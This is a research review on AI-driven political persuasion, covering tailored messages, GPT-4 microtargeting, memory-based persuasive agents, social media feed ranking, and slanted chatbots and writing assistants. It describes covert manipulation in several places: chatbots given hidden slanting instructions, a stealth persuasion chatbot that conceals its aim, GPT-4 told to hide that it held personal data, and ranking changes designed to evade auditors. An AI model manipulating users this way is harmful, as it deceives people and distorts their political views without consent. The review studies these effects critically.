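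Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* that these designs don't isolate the effect of matching. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that in such tests generally, a platform's algorithm shows each advertisement to the mix of users it considers most suitable, so two advertisements aimed at the same audience can reach different people. If Facebook showed one of the beauty advertisements to more women who often shop online, that advertisement would sell more even if matching it to personality had no effect.

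In their *Reply to Eckles et al.*, Matz and colleagues accepted that such algorithms can undermine field studies but thought them unlikely to explain this pattern of results. In the beauty study, advertisements for extraverts and introverts each sold better to the audience they matched, so a general tendency to find likely buyers does not fully explain the difference. However, early sales from matched advertisements could have taught the algorithm where to find more buyers. In that case, matching had a real effect, but the final figures exaggerate it.

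Matz and colleagues later tested AI-written messages in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024). In one study, participants said how much of $100 they would donate to politicians who used liberal or conservative messages. For each standard deviation that a participant was more liberal, the politician with the liberal message gained about $2 relative to the one with the conservative message. Most of this effect came from messages about fairness and loyalty.

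*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also reports small gains from matching political advertisements to personality, across four studies. Its simulation suggests that a better match would lead an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 people to rate an advertisement above the middle of a five-point scale of persuasiveness. The simulation counts these people as "persuaded", but the figure doesn't measure how many would change their vote, and Chen and colleagues warn against this kind of measure.

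Knowing that a message is tailored to them doesn't seem to protect people. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) used pop-ups to warn people about political advertisements tailored to their personality. The advertisements kept their advantage in all three studies.

### Political messages chosen or written for the voter

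A fairer test compares a tailored message with the best single message. The psychologist Ben Tappin and colleagues ran such a test, which MIT News described in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (2023). They first showed over 23,000 Americans video advertisements about an immigration bill or a universal basic income and measured which ones persuaded which people. They then showed more than 5,000 new participants the best overall advertisement, a random one, or one that a statistical model had chosen for them using one to four of their characteristics.

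Choosing which advertisement to show each person by one characteristic, such as party, could make the advertisements 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best one. Using more characteristics added nothing. If the single best advertisement had an effect of 2 points, a 70% gain would add only 1.4 points. The gain varied considerably between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

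Jacobs-Harukawa reported a much larger effect from a survey experiment during the 2020 American election. Among people who had no party allegiance and had not yet voted, targeting raised the share opposed to Joe Biden by 8.7 percentage points. But this result comes from a narrow group of participants, and small groups are more likely to show large effects by chance.

After GPT-4 came out in 2023, researchers could generate messages for each reader instead of choosing from finished advertisements. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word messages for an experiment with 8,587 Americans. They gave the model between one and nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion, occupation and party, and told it to use them without revealing that it had them. Other participants received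 a generic message or one tailored to false details, and a control group received no message.

| Issue | Generic message (points) | True details (points) | False details (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, the generic message was slightly more persuasive than the accurately tailored one, though chance could explain the difference. On China and NATO, tailoring made the messages clearly less persuasive. Tailoring a message to nine facts about the reader worked no better than using one, and no particular fact helped more than any other.

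Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best argument for a policy may appeal to almost everyone, which leaves nothing to gain from tailoring. GPT-4 may have misjudged what each group believes. Or it may have known the average view of, say, Democrats but treated them all as identical, which could make its messages sound stereotyped. On NATO, the generic message beat both tailored versions, and false details about the reader did much more harm than true ones. This fits the second and third explanations better than the first, and suggests that unhelpful details can lead a model away from its best argument.

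*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from two experiments. AI messages generally moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but there was no evidence that microtargeted messages worked better than a single generic one.

A campaign may also gain by choosing whom to address, even if it has only one message. If an advertisement moves half of the voters 3 points towards a candidate and the other half 1 point away, sending it to everyone moves voters an average of 1 point towards the candidate. Sending it only to the first half raises the average across all voters to 1.5 points. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) examined advertisements that discouraged voting in the 2016 American election. According to On Wisconsin, a university magazine, more than 10,000 people installed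 an app that recorded every advertisement they saw for six weeks. Those who saw the voter suppression advertisements on Facebook were 1.9% less likely to vote. The researchers did not assign the advertisements at random, so advertisers may have picked people who were already less likely to vote.

### Personal data in conversation

A chatbot could use personal information throughout a conversation rather than in a single message. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the human or AI opponent received personal information about the participant.

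When GPT-4 had that information, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans. If the chance of this would otherwise be 50%, it rises to about 64%. Without the information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human debaters were not detectably more persuasive with the same kind of information.

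Dividing one figure by the other suggests that personal data raised GPT-4's odds by about half. That estimate is rough because each condition had only about 150 debates, and the 95% interval for the 81.7% figure runs from 26.3% to 161.4%. The comparison with humans also mixes the benefit of personal data with GPT-4's other advantages.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) obtained a far more precise estimate with newer models and tens of thousands of participants. They tried three methods of personalisation. The first gave the chatbot the participant's initial rating of the policy and written explanation of it. The second trained models on conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine further details, including age, party and trust in AI. The third gave all of this information to the reward model. Personalisation increased persuasion by an average of 0.4 points (95% interval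 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The effect is probably real, but it is less than a fifth of the gain from telling a chatbot to argue with facts.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare tailored messages with. In the example with two groups, a matched message beats a mismatched one by 2 points, but tailoring gains only 1 point over the best single message. Matz and colleagues mostly compared matched messages with mismatched ones, which overstates the benefit of tailoring for a campaign that already has a good generic message. In the NATO test by Hackenburg and Margetts, accurate tailoring beat false tailoring by almost 5 points but was still less persuasive than the generic message.

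The basis for the tailoring also matters. Tappin and colleagues chose among advertisements whose effects on different groups they had already measured, while GPT-4 predicted what would appeal to a reader from a short description of them. Measured responses are a better guide than such predictions, which may be why tailoring to one characteristic helped in Tappin's study and tailoring to nine didn't in the GPT-4 study.

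A chatbot without personal data still learns about people from the objections they raise in conversation. Data collected in advance may add little to this, which would help explain the small effect in the 2025 study. It doesn't explain why Salvi and colleagues, who also used conversations, found a larger effect. The different format of their debates might be the reason, or their estimate may be too high because their sample was small. The estimate of under 1 point deserves more weight for chatbots that know only a few facts about a person.

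### Assistants that remember their users

None of these experiments tested an assistant with access to months of a user's private conversations. The researchers tailored messages using a single Facebook like, a short list of traits, or a paragraph the participant had written that day. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may have told it about his debts, his marriage and the arguments he can't stand.

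Such an assistant could also learn which messages persuade him. David Rand, who worked with Tappin, told MIT News that Facebook can improve its targeting of ordinary advertisements because it learns who bought the product, whereas campaigns rarely get reliable information about what voters think or how they voted. A chatbot that raises a subject in March can see how the user talks about it in June, and could then estimate his response to a message from his own past reactions instead of guessing from his age and party.

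*MERIT* (2026) describes a persuasive agent designed to tailor its messages to the same user over several years of conversations. The agent records past sessions, the user's current trust and receptiveness, which strategies have worked, and how the user negotiates. If a car owner had twice ignored a discount but responded to a warning about repair costs, the agent could begin with repair costs the next time. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) uses a person's history to predict how persuasive they will find a message.

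A system can store a long history of a user's conversations and still use it poorly. *PRAGMA* (2026) tested whether systems could give personal guidance based on long records of earlier conversations, in which the user's circumstances changed and some of the user's assumptions were wrong. The systems struggled to find the relevant conversations and to apply what was in them. *PRAGMA* measured the quality of advice, not persuasion, but a system trying to persuade would face the same difficulty. For example, it would have to find the conversation about a user's sick mother before it could mention her in an argument about hospital funding.

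Even if an assistant remembers everything a user has told it, this adds little to its persuasiveness if the same argument about hospital waiting lists works best on nearly everyone. Months of conversation might have a larger effect by building the user's trust, making him more willing to accept whatever the assistant tells him, tailored or not.

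## How the ranking of social media feeds changes attitudes

When researchers have changed the order of posts in real users' social media feeds, the effects on political attitudes have been small or too small to detect.

### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

When someone opens Facebook or X, the recommender system gathers posts from accounts the person follows and often from strangers whose posts similar users liked. It predicts how likely the person is to like, comment on, share or otherwise react to each one. It then combines these predictions into a single score for each post and sorts the posts from highest to lowest.

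A simple version of the score for user u and post i is:

score(u, i) = w₁p₁(u, i) + w₂p₂(u, i) + … + wₙpₙ(u, i)

Here pₖ(u, i) is the predicted probability that the user will react to the post in way k, and wₖ is the weight the company gives to that reaction. The probabilities differ between users, but the company can use the same weights for everyone. It can give a negative weight to reactions it wants to avoid, such as reporting a post.

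Suppose a feed is ranking two posts, a neighbour's photograph of her garden and an angry complaint about the local council. In the invented numbers below, a like has a weight of 1 and a share has a weight of 2.

| Post | Like | Comment | Share | Score if a comment counts 1 | Score if a comment counts 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden photograph | 10% | 1% | 2% | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Complaint about the council | 4% | 5% | 2% | 0.13 | 0.28 |

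At first, the photograph scores 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.15 and appears above the complaint. If the company raises the weight of a comment from 1 to 4, the complaint moves to the top, as it would with any comment weight above 1.5. The posts and predictions have not changed, and nothing in the formula refers to politics. The engineers may only have wanted more conversation, but many users will now see more anger about the council.

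A post's position affects whether people choose to read it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of ten popular posts and asked which ones they wanted to read. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that someone would choose it by about 40%. If 30% of people would choose a post at the top, about 20% would choose it in the lower positions. Few participants thought position had influenced them, and they rated a post as equally trustworthy wherever it appeared.

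Ranking by predicted engagement also favours sensational, moralising and hostile posts, which attract more engagement according to earlier research cited by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. In a controlled experiment reported in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), a personalised ranking that rewarded engagement made audiences more polarised. But Stray and colleagues warn that experiments on simulated platforms have been inconclusive and that their results may not apply to real platforms.

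### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

During the 2020 American presidential election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test the effects of removing the ranked feed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting users to keep their ranked feed or see the newest posts first for three months.

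According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the chronological feed raised the share of political posts on Facebook by 15%. Posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%, while uncivil posts fell by 43%. The change also reduced the time people spent on the platforms by about a fifth. Participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time there than the average American user, while those switched to the chronological feed spent 37% more.

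The researchers found no significant difference in participants' political knowledge, disagreement over policy, or affective polarisation (hostility between supporters of rival parties). Two companion experiments on Facebook produced similar results. One removed reshared posts, and the other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) lists several explanations that the researchers offered. Three months may have been too short. Participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which could have influenced what those friends shared. Facebook was only one of many sources of political information in a fiercely contested election. Some effects may also have cancelled out, since the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy posts but fewer uncivil ones.

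The experiment found no effect on affective polarisation, but it could have missed one smaller than about 0.03 standard deviations.

The academics who worked with Meta had the final say over what they published, and Meta could reject their proposed designs only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. But Michael Wagner, a professor whose job was to scrutinise the collaboration, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Iyer reports that Wagner still considered the studies rigorous.

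### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Facebook's users already had a ranked feed when the experiment began, so the researchers could only test the effect of removing it. X lets users choose between "For you", a ranked feed that includes posts from strangers, and "Following", which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used this choice to test the effects of switching the ranked feed on and off, without the company's cooperation.

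In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand. Some participants therefore kept the feed they had, some switched to the ranked feed, and others switched away from it.

The table shows how each switch changed the share of people giving an answer or following an account, compared with people who kept the same feed. The first row averages several policy issues.

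| Outcome | Algorithm turned on (percentage points) | 95% interval | Algorithm turned off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 | −1.0 |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | 1.8 to 13.0 | −0.8 |
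| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | 0.5 to 7.0 | +0.2 |

Turning the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move them back. None of the changes in the last column could be distinguished from zero. Turning the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on affective polarisation or party identification.

The finding about turning the algorithm on comes from a modest sample, the 1,206 participants who had started with the chronological feed. Researchers tracked followed accounts for just 556 of them, so the 3.7-point increase in following conservative accounts amounts to about ten people. Several intervals in the table nearly include zero. Gauthier and colleagues found stronger evidence when they combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations (interval 0.04 to 0.21).

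The change seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably, but if the difference is real, the ranked feed mostly strengthened views among people already receptive to conservative posts.

### Why turning the algorithm off may not undo its effects

Gauthier and colleagues asked some participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their ranked and chronological feeds, to find out what the algorithm was promoting. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. The ranked feed also contained about 20% more conservative posts, about 3% more liberal posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer posts from news organisations.

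The researchers suggest that this content has a lasting influence because it leads people to follow new accounts. Suppose a woman turns on the ranked feed in July and starts following a conservative activist she had never heard of. If she returns to the chronological feed in September, his posts will still appear because she now follows him.

The recorded feeds support this explanation. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people who had turned it on had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never turned it on. This is an increase of 9 percentage points, with a wide interval of roughly 3 to 16 because few participants shared their feeds.

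This mechanism could reconcile the results from X and Meta. Facebook users had spent years with a ranked feed, choosing pages and groups that Facebook's software had shown them. Removing the ranking for three months left those connections in place. The 2020 experiments may therefore have measured the effect of removing an algorithm after much of its influence on users' attitudes had already occurred. Confirming this would require turning on a ranked feed for Facebook users who had never had one, and almost no such users exist.

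Gauthier and colleagues also point to studies in which people left Facebook and so lost contact with the accounts they followed. One study, in 2018, reported less political polarisation among those who left. In another, during the 2020 election, people who left reported slightly less support for Trump, but the change did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.

Personality could instead explain why turning the algorithm on had a different effect from turning it off. People who had chosen the chronological feed on X were slightly older and more educated than the rest, and they used the platform more for news. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not rule out traits they had not measured. For example, people who change the default setting may also react differently to unfamiliar posts.

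X's algorithm may have shifted users towards conservative positions without anyone at the company intending it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promoted posts that attracted engagement, and that these happened to be more conservative at that time and place. An earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content long before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Ranking posts by engagement might favour the left in another country.

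### Moving hostile posts up or down

Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once, so researchers can learn more about a particular kind of post by moving only those posts within the feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a version of which appeared in *Science* in 2025.

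During the summer of the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X were recruited for a study and installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For you" feed and sent it to an LLM. The model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility towards the other party or democracy, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile.

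The study lasted ten days, and the researchers changed the feeds only in the last seven. For some participants, the extension pushed hostile posts so far down the feed that they saw 91% fewer than a control group did. For others, it added about 11 hostile posts a day that matched their political side. The researchers then measured participants' feelings towards the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer", which runs from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm).

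Seeing fewer hostile posts made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1), and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Someone who would have rated the other party at 30 might therefore rate it at about 32 or 27.5. People also reported more anger and sadness while reading a feed with extra hostile posts, but the researchers detected no lasting effect on these emotions. The final survey came one day after the study ended, too soon to show whether the change in warmth towards the other party lasted.

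About three-quarters of the participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X, and none of the usual measures of engagement changed detectably. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. A platform might therefore be able to show less hostility without losing much business.

Stray and colleagues tried a similar approach for longer and on more platforms. Between September 2024 and February 2025, their browser extension applied one of five alternative rankings to people's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. They analysed data from 9,386 people, including a control group that kept the platforms' ordinary rankings. One ranking moved up posts that showed compassion or reasoning and moved down insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

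On average, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. They reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, which is small enough that the 2020 Meta experiments could have missed it. The researchers detected no change in support for political violence. Participants spent about 20 seconds more per day on X and about 20 seconds less on Facebook.

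Six months of altered feeds therefore had no larger effect than one week did in the study by Piccardi and colleagues. The rankings and platforms differed, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that small effects keep adding up while a feed remains altered.

### What trials on individuals can miss

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for all users. Their extension could not change feeds in phone apps, where most people use social media. If the ranking changed for everyone, people who felt less hostile might also share fewer hostile posts with their friends, and politicians and journalists might adapt to the kinds of posts that the new ranking promoted.

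A platform-wide change could also affect who shares an audience with whom, even if it didn't change anyone's attitudes. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) simulated such a change using Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022. Their model first estimates which posts from politicians and news outlets each user sees, then estimates what the user retweets. They fitted the model to real retweets and then replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one.

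In the simulation, users spread their retweets over a wider range of accounts. Segregation also fell in every month studied, meaning that groups of politicians and news outlets shared more of their audience. A survey of individual attitudes would not detect this change, because segregation is a property of the whole network.

The simulation measures retweets, not opinions, so people could share more varied sources without agreeing with them. The model also overstated how segregated the debate was. And it treats the posts of politicians and news outlets as fixed, though they might write differently if the ranking changed.

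### Search results

The order of search results may also influence people. In *The search engine manipulation effect*, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson (2015) gave participants a mock search engine containing web pages about election candidates. Some participants saw pages favourable to one candidate ranked first, while others saw pages favourable to the rival ranked first. The order influenced which candidate they preferred.

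In several of these experiments, researchers asked Americans about Australian election candidates whom most participants knew little about. Another experiment studied undecided voters during an Indian general election, which is closer to real conditions. But participants used a search engine supplied by the researchers and stated their preference soon afterwards, whereas voters outside the experiment hear from rival sources for weeks before they vote. The experiments show that strongly slanted search rankings can influence people who depend on them for information, but they don't show that such rankings could decide an election.

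Even if a real search engine could have this effect, its results may not be slanted. Gauthier and colleagues note that studies of Google's search engine have found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which personalisation shows people mostly information that fits their existing views. A uniform slant would be a different problem, because it would move the same candidate's pages to the top for everyone.

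### What an owner could do with the weights

An owner who wanted to influence politics could start by changing the existing weights in the ranking formula. If comments went mainly to posts from one political camp, giving comments more weight would promote that camp without any mention of politics in the formula. The owner could easily defend the change as a commercial decision, but it would be imprecise, because it would also promote everything else that people comment on.

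The company could influence attitudes more directly by including the content of posts in the score. An LLM could estimate how strongly each post supports a new road toll, from 0 to 1, and the company could multiply that estimate by 0.05 and add the result to the post's score. A strongly supportive post with an estimate of 1 would rise from 0.14 to 0.19 and overtake the garden photograph at 0.15. Piccardi and colleagues have already sorted posts by their political content with a browser extension, which added about three seconds to the time the feed first took to load. The company that owns the platform could do this for every user, including those on phones.

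The owner might not need to keep the slant in place. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about the mechanism, promoting certain activists for a few weeks could win them followers who stayed after the ranking weights returned to normal. Auditors who examined the ranking later would find nothing unusual. Platforms can also change their algorithms without telling outside researchers, even in the middle of an experiment.

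These methods are likely to have limited effects. X's ranked feed changed views on current events but not party loyalty, and it seems to have had little effect on Democrats. A platform's owner can only promote posts that somebody has written, and users who dislike what they see can scroll past or leave. X also reaches only part of the public directly. Belén Laspra, a researcher at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that about 21% of American adults say they use it, though journalists and politicians carry arguments made there to a wider audience.

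None of the feed experiments tested a ranking designed to spread one chosen belief. Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostility people saw, and no one has shown that X's algorithm was built to make its users more conservative. A deliberate campaign could have a larger effect because whoever ran it could measure the results and adjust the ranking weights every week, or a smaller one if users noticed and stopped trusting the feed. Researchers have not yet followed people for years or compared how they vote after using differently ranked feeds. The experiments also did not test algorithms that select today's posts for their effect on what a user will click next month.

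## Slanted answers from chatbots used for everyday tasks

Unlike a recommender system, which can only promote what people have posted, a chatbot writes its own answers. If those answers favour one side, they may influence someone who only wanted help with an email or a summary of a historical event. In short experiments, slanted help has moved average attitudes by 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. In an eight-week field experiment, it moved them by about 0.03 standard deviations.

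### How a slant gets into an answer

An answer can be slanted even if every sentence in it is true. A summary of a strike might describe the workers' low wages and leave out the shops that had to close, or do the opposite.

An LLM tends to reproduce views that are common in its training text. If most articles about a strike describe it as a struggle for fair pay, the model's summaries probably will too. State media may therefore influence a chatbot's answers if they supply much of the training text in a language.

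Post-training can add a slant without anyone intending it. Developers often pay people to compare draft answers and train the model to produce the kind these raters prefer. If most raters share a political outlook, the model may learn to favour it. The Centre for Policy Studies, a centre-right British think tank, reported in 2024 that 23 of 24 AI platforms gave left-leaning answers in almost every category of question about public policy, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) note in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* that such leanings can be difficult to remove.

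Whoever runs a chatbot can also slant its answers without retraining the model, by adding instructions that users never see. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues used this method in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) to build a writing assistant that either praised or criticised social media. Whenever a participant paused, the assistant sent the draft to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, preceded by a hidden request to explain why social media was good (or bad) for society. When a participant argued strongly for the other side, the model followed the participant's argument instead, so the researchers inserted a second hidden request just before the latest sentence. Independent raters judged that 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side.

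Many chatbots also search the web and base their answers on what they find, so the choice of sources matters too. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI produces with AI, cites more right-leaning news sources than Wikipedia does on religion, history, literature and art, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study*. The comparison covered Wikipedia's most-edited pages, which probably include unusually many controversial subjects.

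Accuracy tests may miss this kind of slant. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on events the BBC had reported hours earlier, and the best answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly. A chatbot could pass such a test and still take most of its facts from one side's newspapers.

### Help with writing

Jakesch and colleagues tested their assistant on 1,506 Americans, who each wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others saw suggested text in grey that continued their sentences, either in favour of social media or against it, and could accept it word by word or ignore it.

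People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote without help to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. The assistants also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group.

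Convenience explains only part of the assistant's effect on the posts. Participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% in full from the assistant. The assistant influenced people who finished quickly the most, but it also influenced those who spent four to six minutes on a post of about five sentences.

Few people noticed the slant. When the assistant contradicted participants' own views, 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 10% when it agreed with them.

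Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments fully explain the change in attitudes, partly because the assistant affected people's first sentences as much as their last. They suggest that people may also infer their opinions from their own behaviour. Someone with no firm view who has just written three sentences about old friends finding each other on Facebook may conclude that she approves of social media. But participants answered the survey in the same session, so the experiment can't show whether the change lasted more than a few minutes.

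*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments with 2,582 participants in total. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. People wrote about issues such as the death penalty, fracking and voting rights for convicts, and their attitudes again moved towards the positions in the assistant's suggestions. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, even when people did not accept the suggested text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

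UNN adds that the assistant influenced people more than similar suggestions shown as fixed text, which supports the idea that arguments alone don't explain the effect. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

Another possible reason is that the assistant influences which ideas a writer considers. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but those ideas came from an opinionated assistant. On her own, a woman writing about the death penalty might have begun with justice for victims' families. If the assistant suggests a sentence about innocent people on death row, she may agree that this is terrible and end up arguing for abolition. The researchers caution that their work does not establish cause and effect.

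People may see such suggestions often. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the two larger experiments, points out in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that autocomplete already appears in Gmail, Google Docs and social media.

### Explanations, advice and summaries

People also use chatbots to learn about unfamiliar subjects. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave each of 299 American Democrats and Republicans a chatbot with a hidden liberal slant, a hidden conservative slant or no deliberate slant. Participants used it to research obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. They mostly treated it like a search engine. About 81% began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6% asked for the chatbot's opinion.

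The researchers compared the slanted chatbots with the neutral one for each party and each type of subject. In five of the eight comparisons, opinions moved detectably towards the slanted chatbot's side. In the other three, the slanted chatbot may have had little room to move opinions further. For example, on subjects that liberals usually support, the supposedly neutral chatbot had already moved both parties in a liberal direction.

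In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four public services. They made a first allocation, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final one. The table shows the average change for the two groups whose chatbot opposed their party's usual position.

| Service | Democrats with a conservative chatbot (percentage points) | Republicans with a liberal chatbot (percentage points) |
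|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

These are large changes for a short conversation, but 48% of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, so many were seeking advice. The city was also imaginary, so they had no personal stake in it. The estimates are imprecise because there were only about 50 people in each combination of party and chatbot. Participants who recognised the bias moved as much as the others, while those who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less.

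Shu and colleagues studied a subtler influence, the framing of accurate historical summaries. Their 1,912 American participants read about two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries. Others read summaries that GPT-4o had written with its default framing, a liberal framing or a conservative framing. Participants then rated their opinions on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate, from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

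The average was 3.47 after reading Wikipedia, 3.57 after GPT-4o's ordinary summaries, 3.67 after the liberal ones and 3.36 after the conservative ones. The difference between Wikipedia and the ordinary summaries equals 2.5 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Liberal framing influenced liberals, moderates and conservatives, while conservative framing mainly influenced conservatives. The conservative instructions may have conflicted with the model's own leanings and produced less effective text.

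The evidence about deliberate framing is stronger than the evidence about GPT-4o's ordinary summaries. Shu and colleagues detected no difference between the ordinary summaries and Wikipedia when they analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Wikipedia is also not a neutral standard, so the comparison shows that the two sources differ but not which is closer to the middle.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gives further reason to doubt that a model's default leanings have much effect. In its experiments, models persuaded people when told to argue for a side, but a model answering naturally had no detectable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

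### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

In all these experiments, every participant encountered slanted material about the subject the researchers then asked about. In ordinary use, someone may ask a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheet formulas for weeks without mentioning politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment designed to capture this difference.

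The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second and third used an unmodified chatbot, but the third then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a two-option question about the policy.

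| Source | What people used | Effect on attitudes (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Writing assistant that favoured social media | 0.22 |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Writing assistant that criticised social media | 0.19 |
| Shu and colleagues | GPT-4o's ordinary summaries | 0.14 |
| Shu and colleagues | Summaries with a liberal framing | 0.28 |
| Shu and colleagues | Summaries with a conservative framing | 0.13 |
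| Kalla | Stealth chatbot for eight weeks | 0.034 |
| Kalla | One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 |

Given the size of the experiment, a simple comparison between two of the three groups would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations if the groups were equally large. The true effect of stealth persuasion could then be zero or as high as 0.12, which is only a third of the effect of the open conversation. Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would narrow that range.

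Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. But some people seek out such conversations, for example by asking a chatbot how to vote, and the argument applies less to them.

The meaning of the small effect depends on how often economic policy came up. If only a tenth of the stealth group ever discussed it, and nobody else's views changed, the average shift among those who did would be 0.34 standard deviations, about as much as the open conversation produced. That would mean stealth persuasion works but the topic rarely came up. If half the group discussed it, the average shift among them would be only about 0.07 on the same assumption, which would mean that arguments dropped into other conversations hardly work at all.

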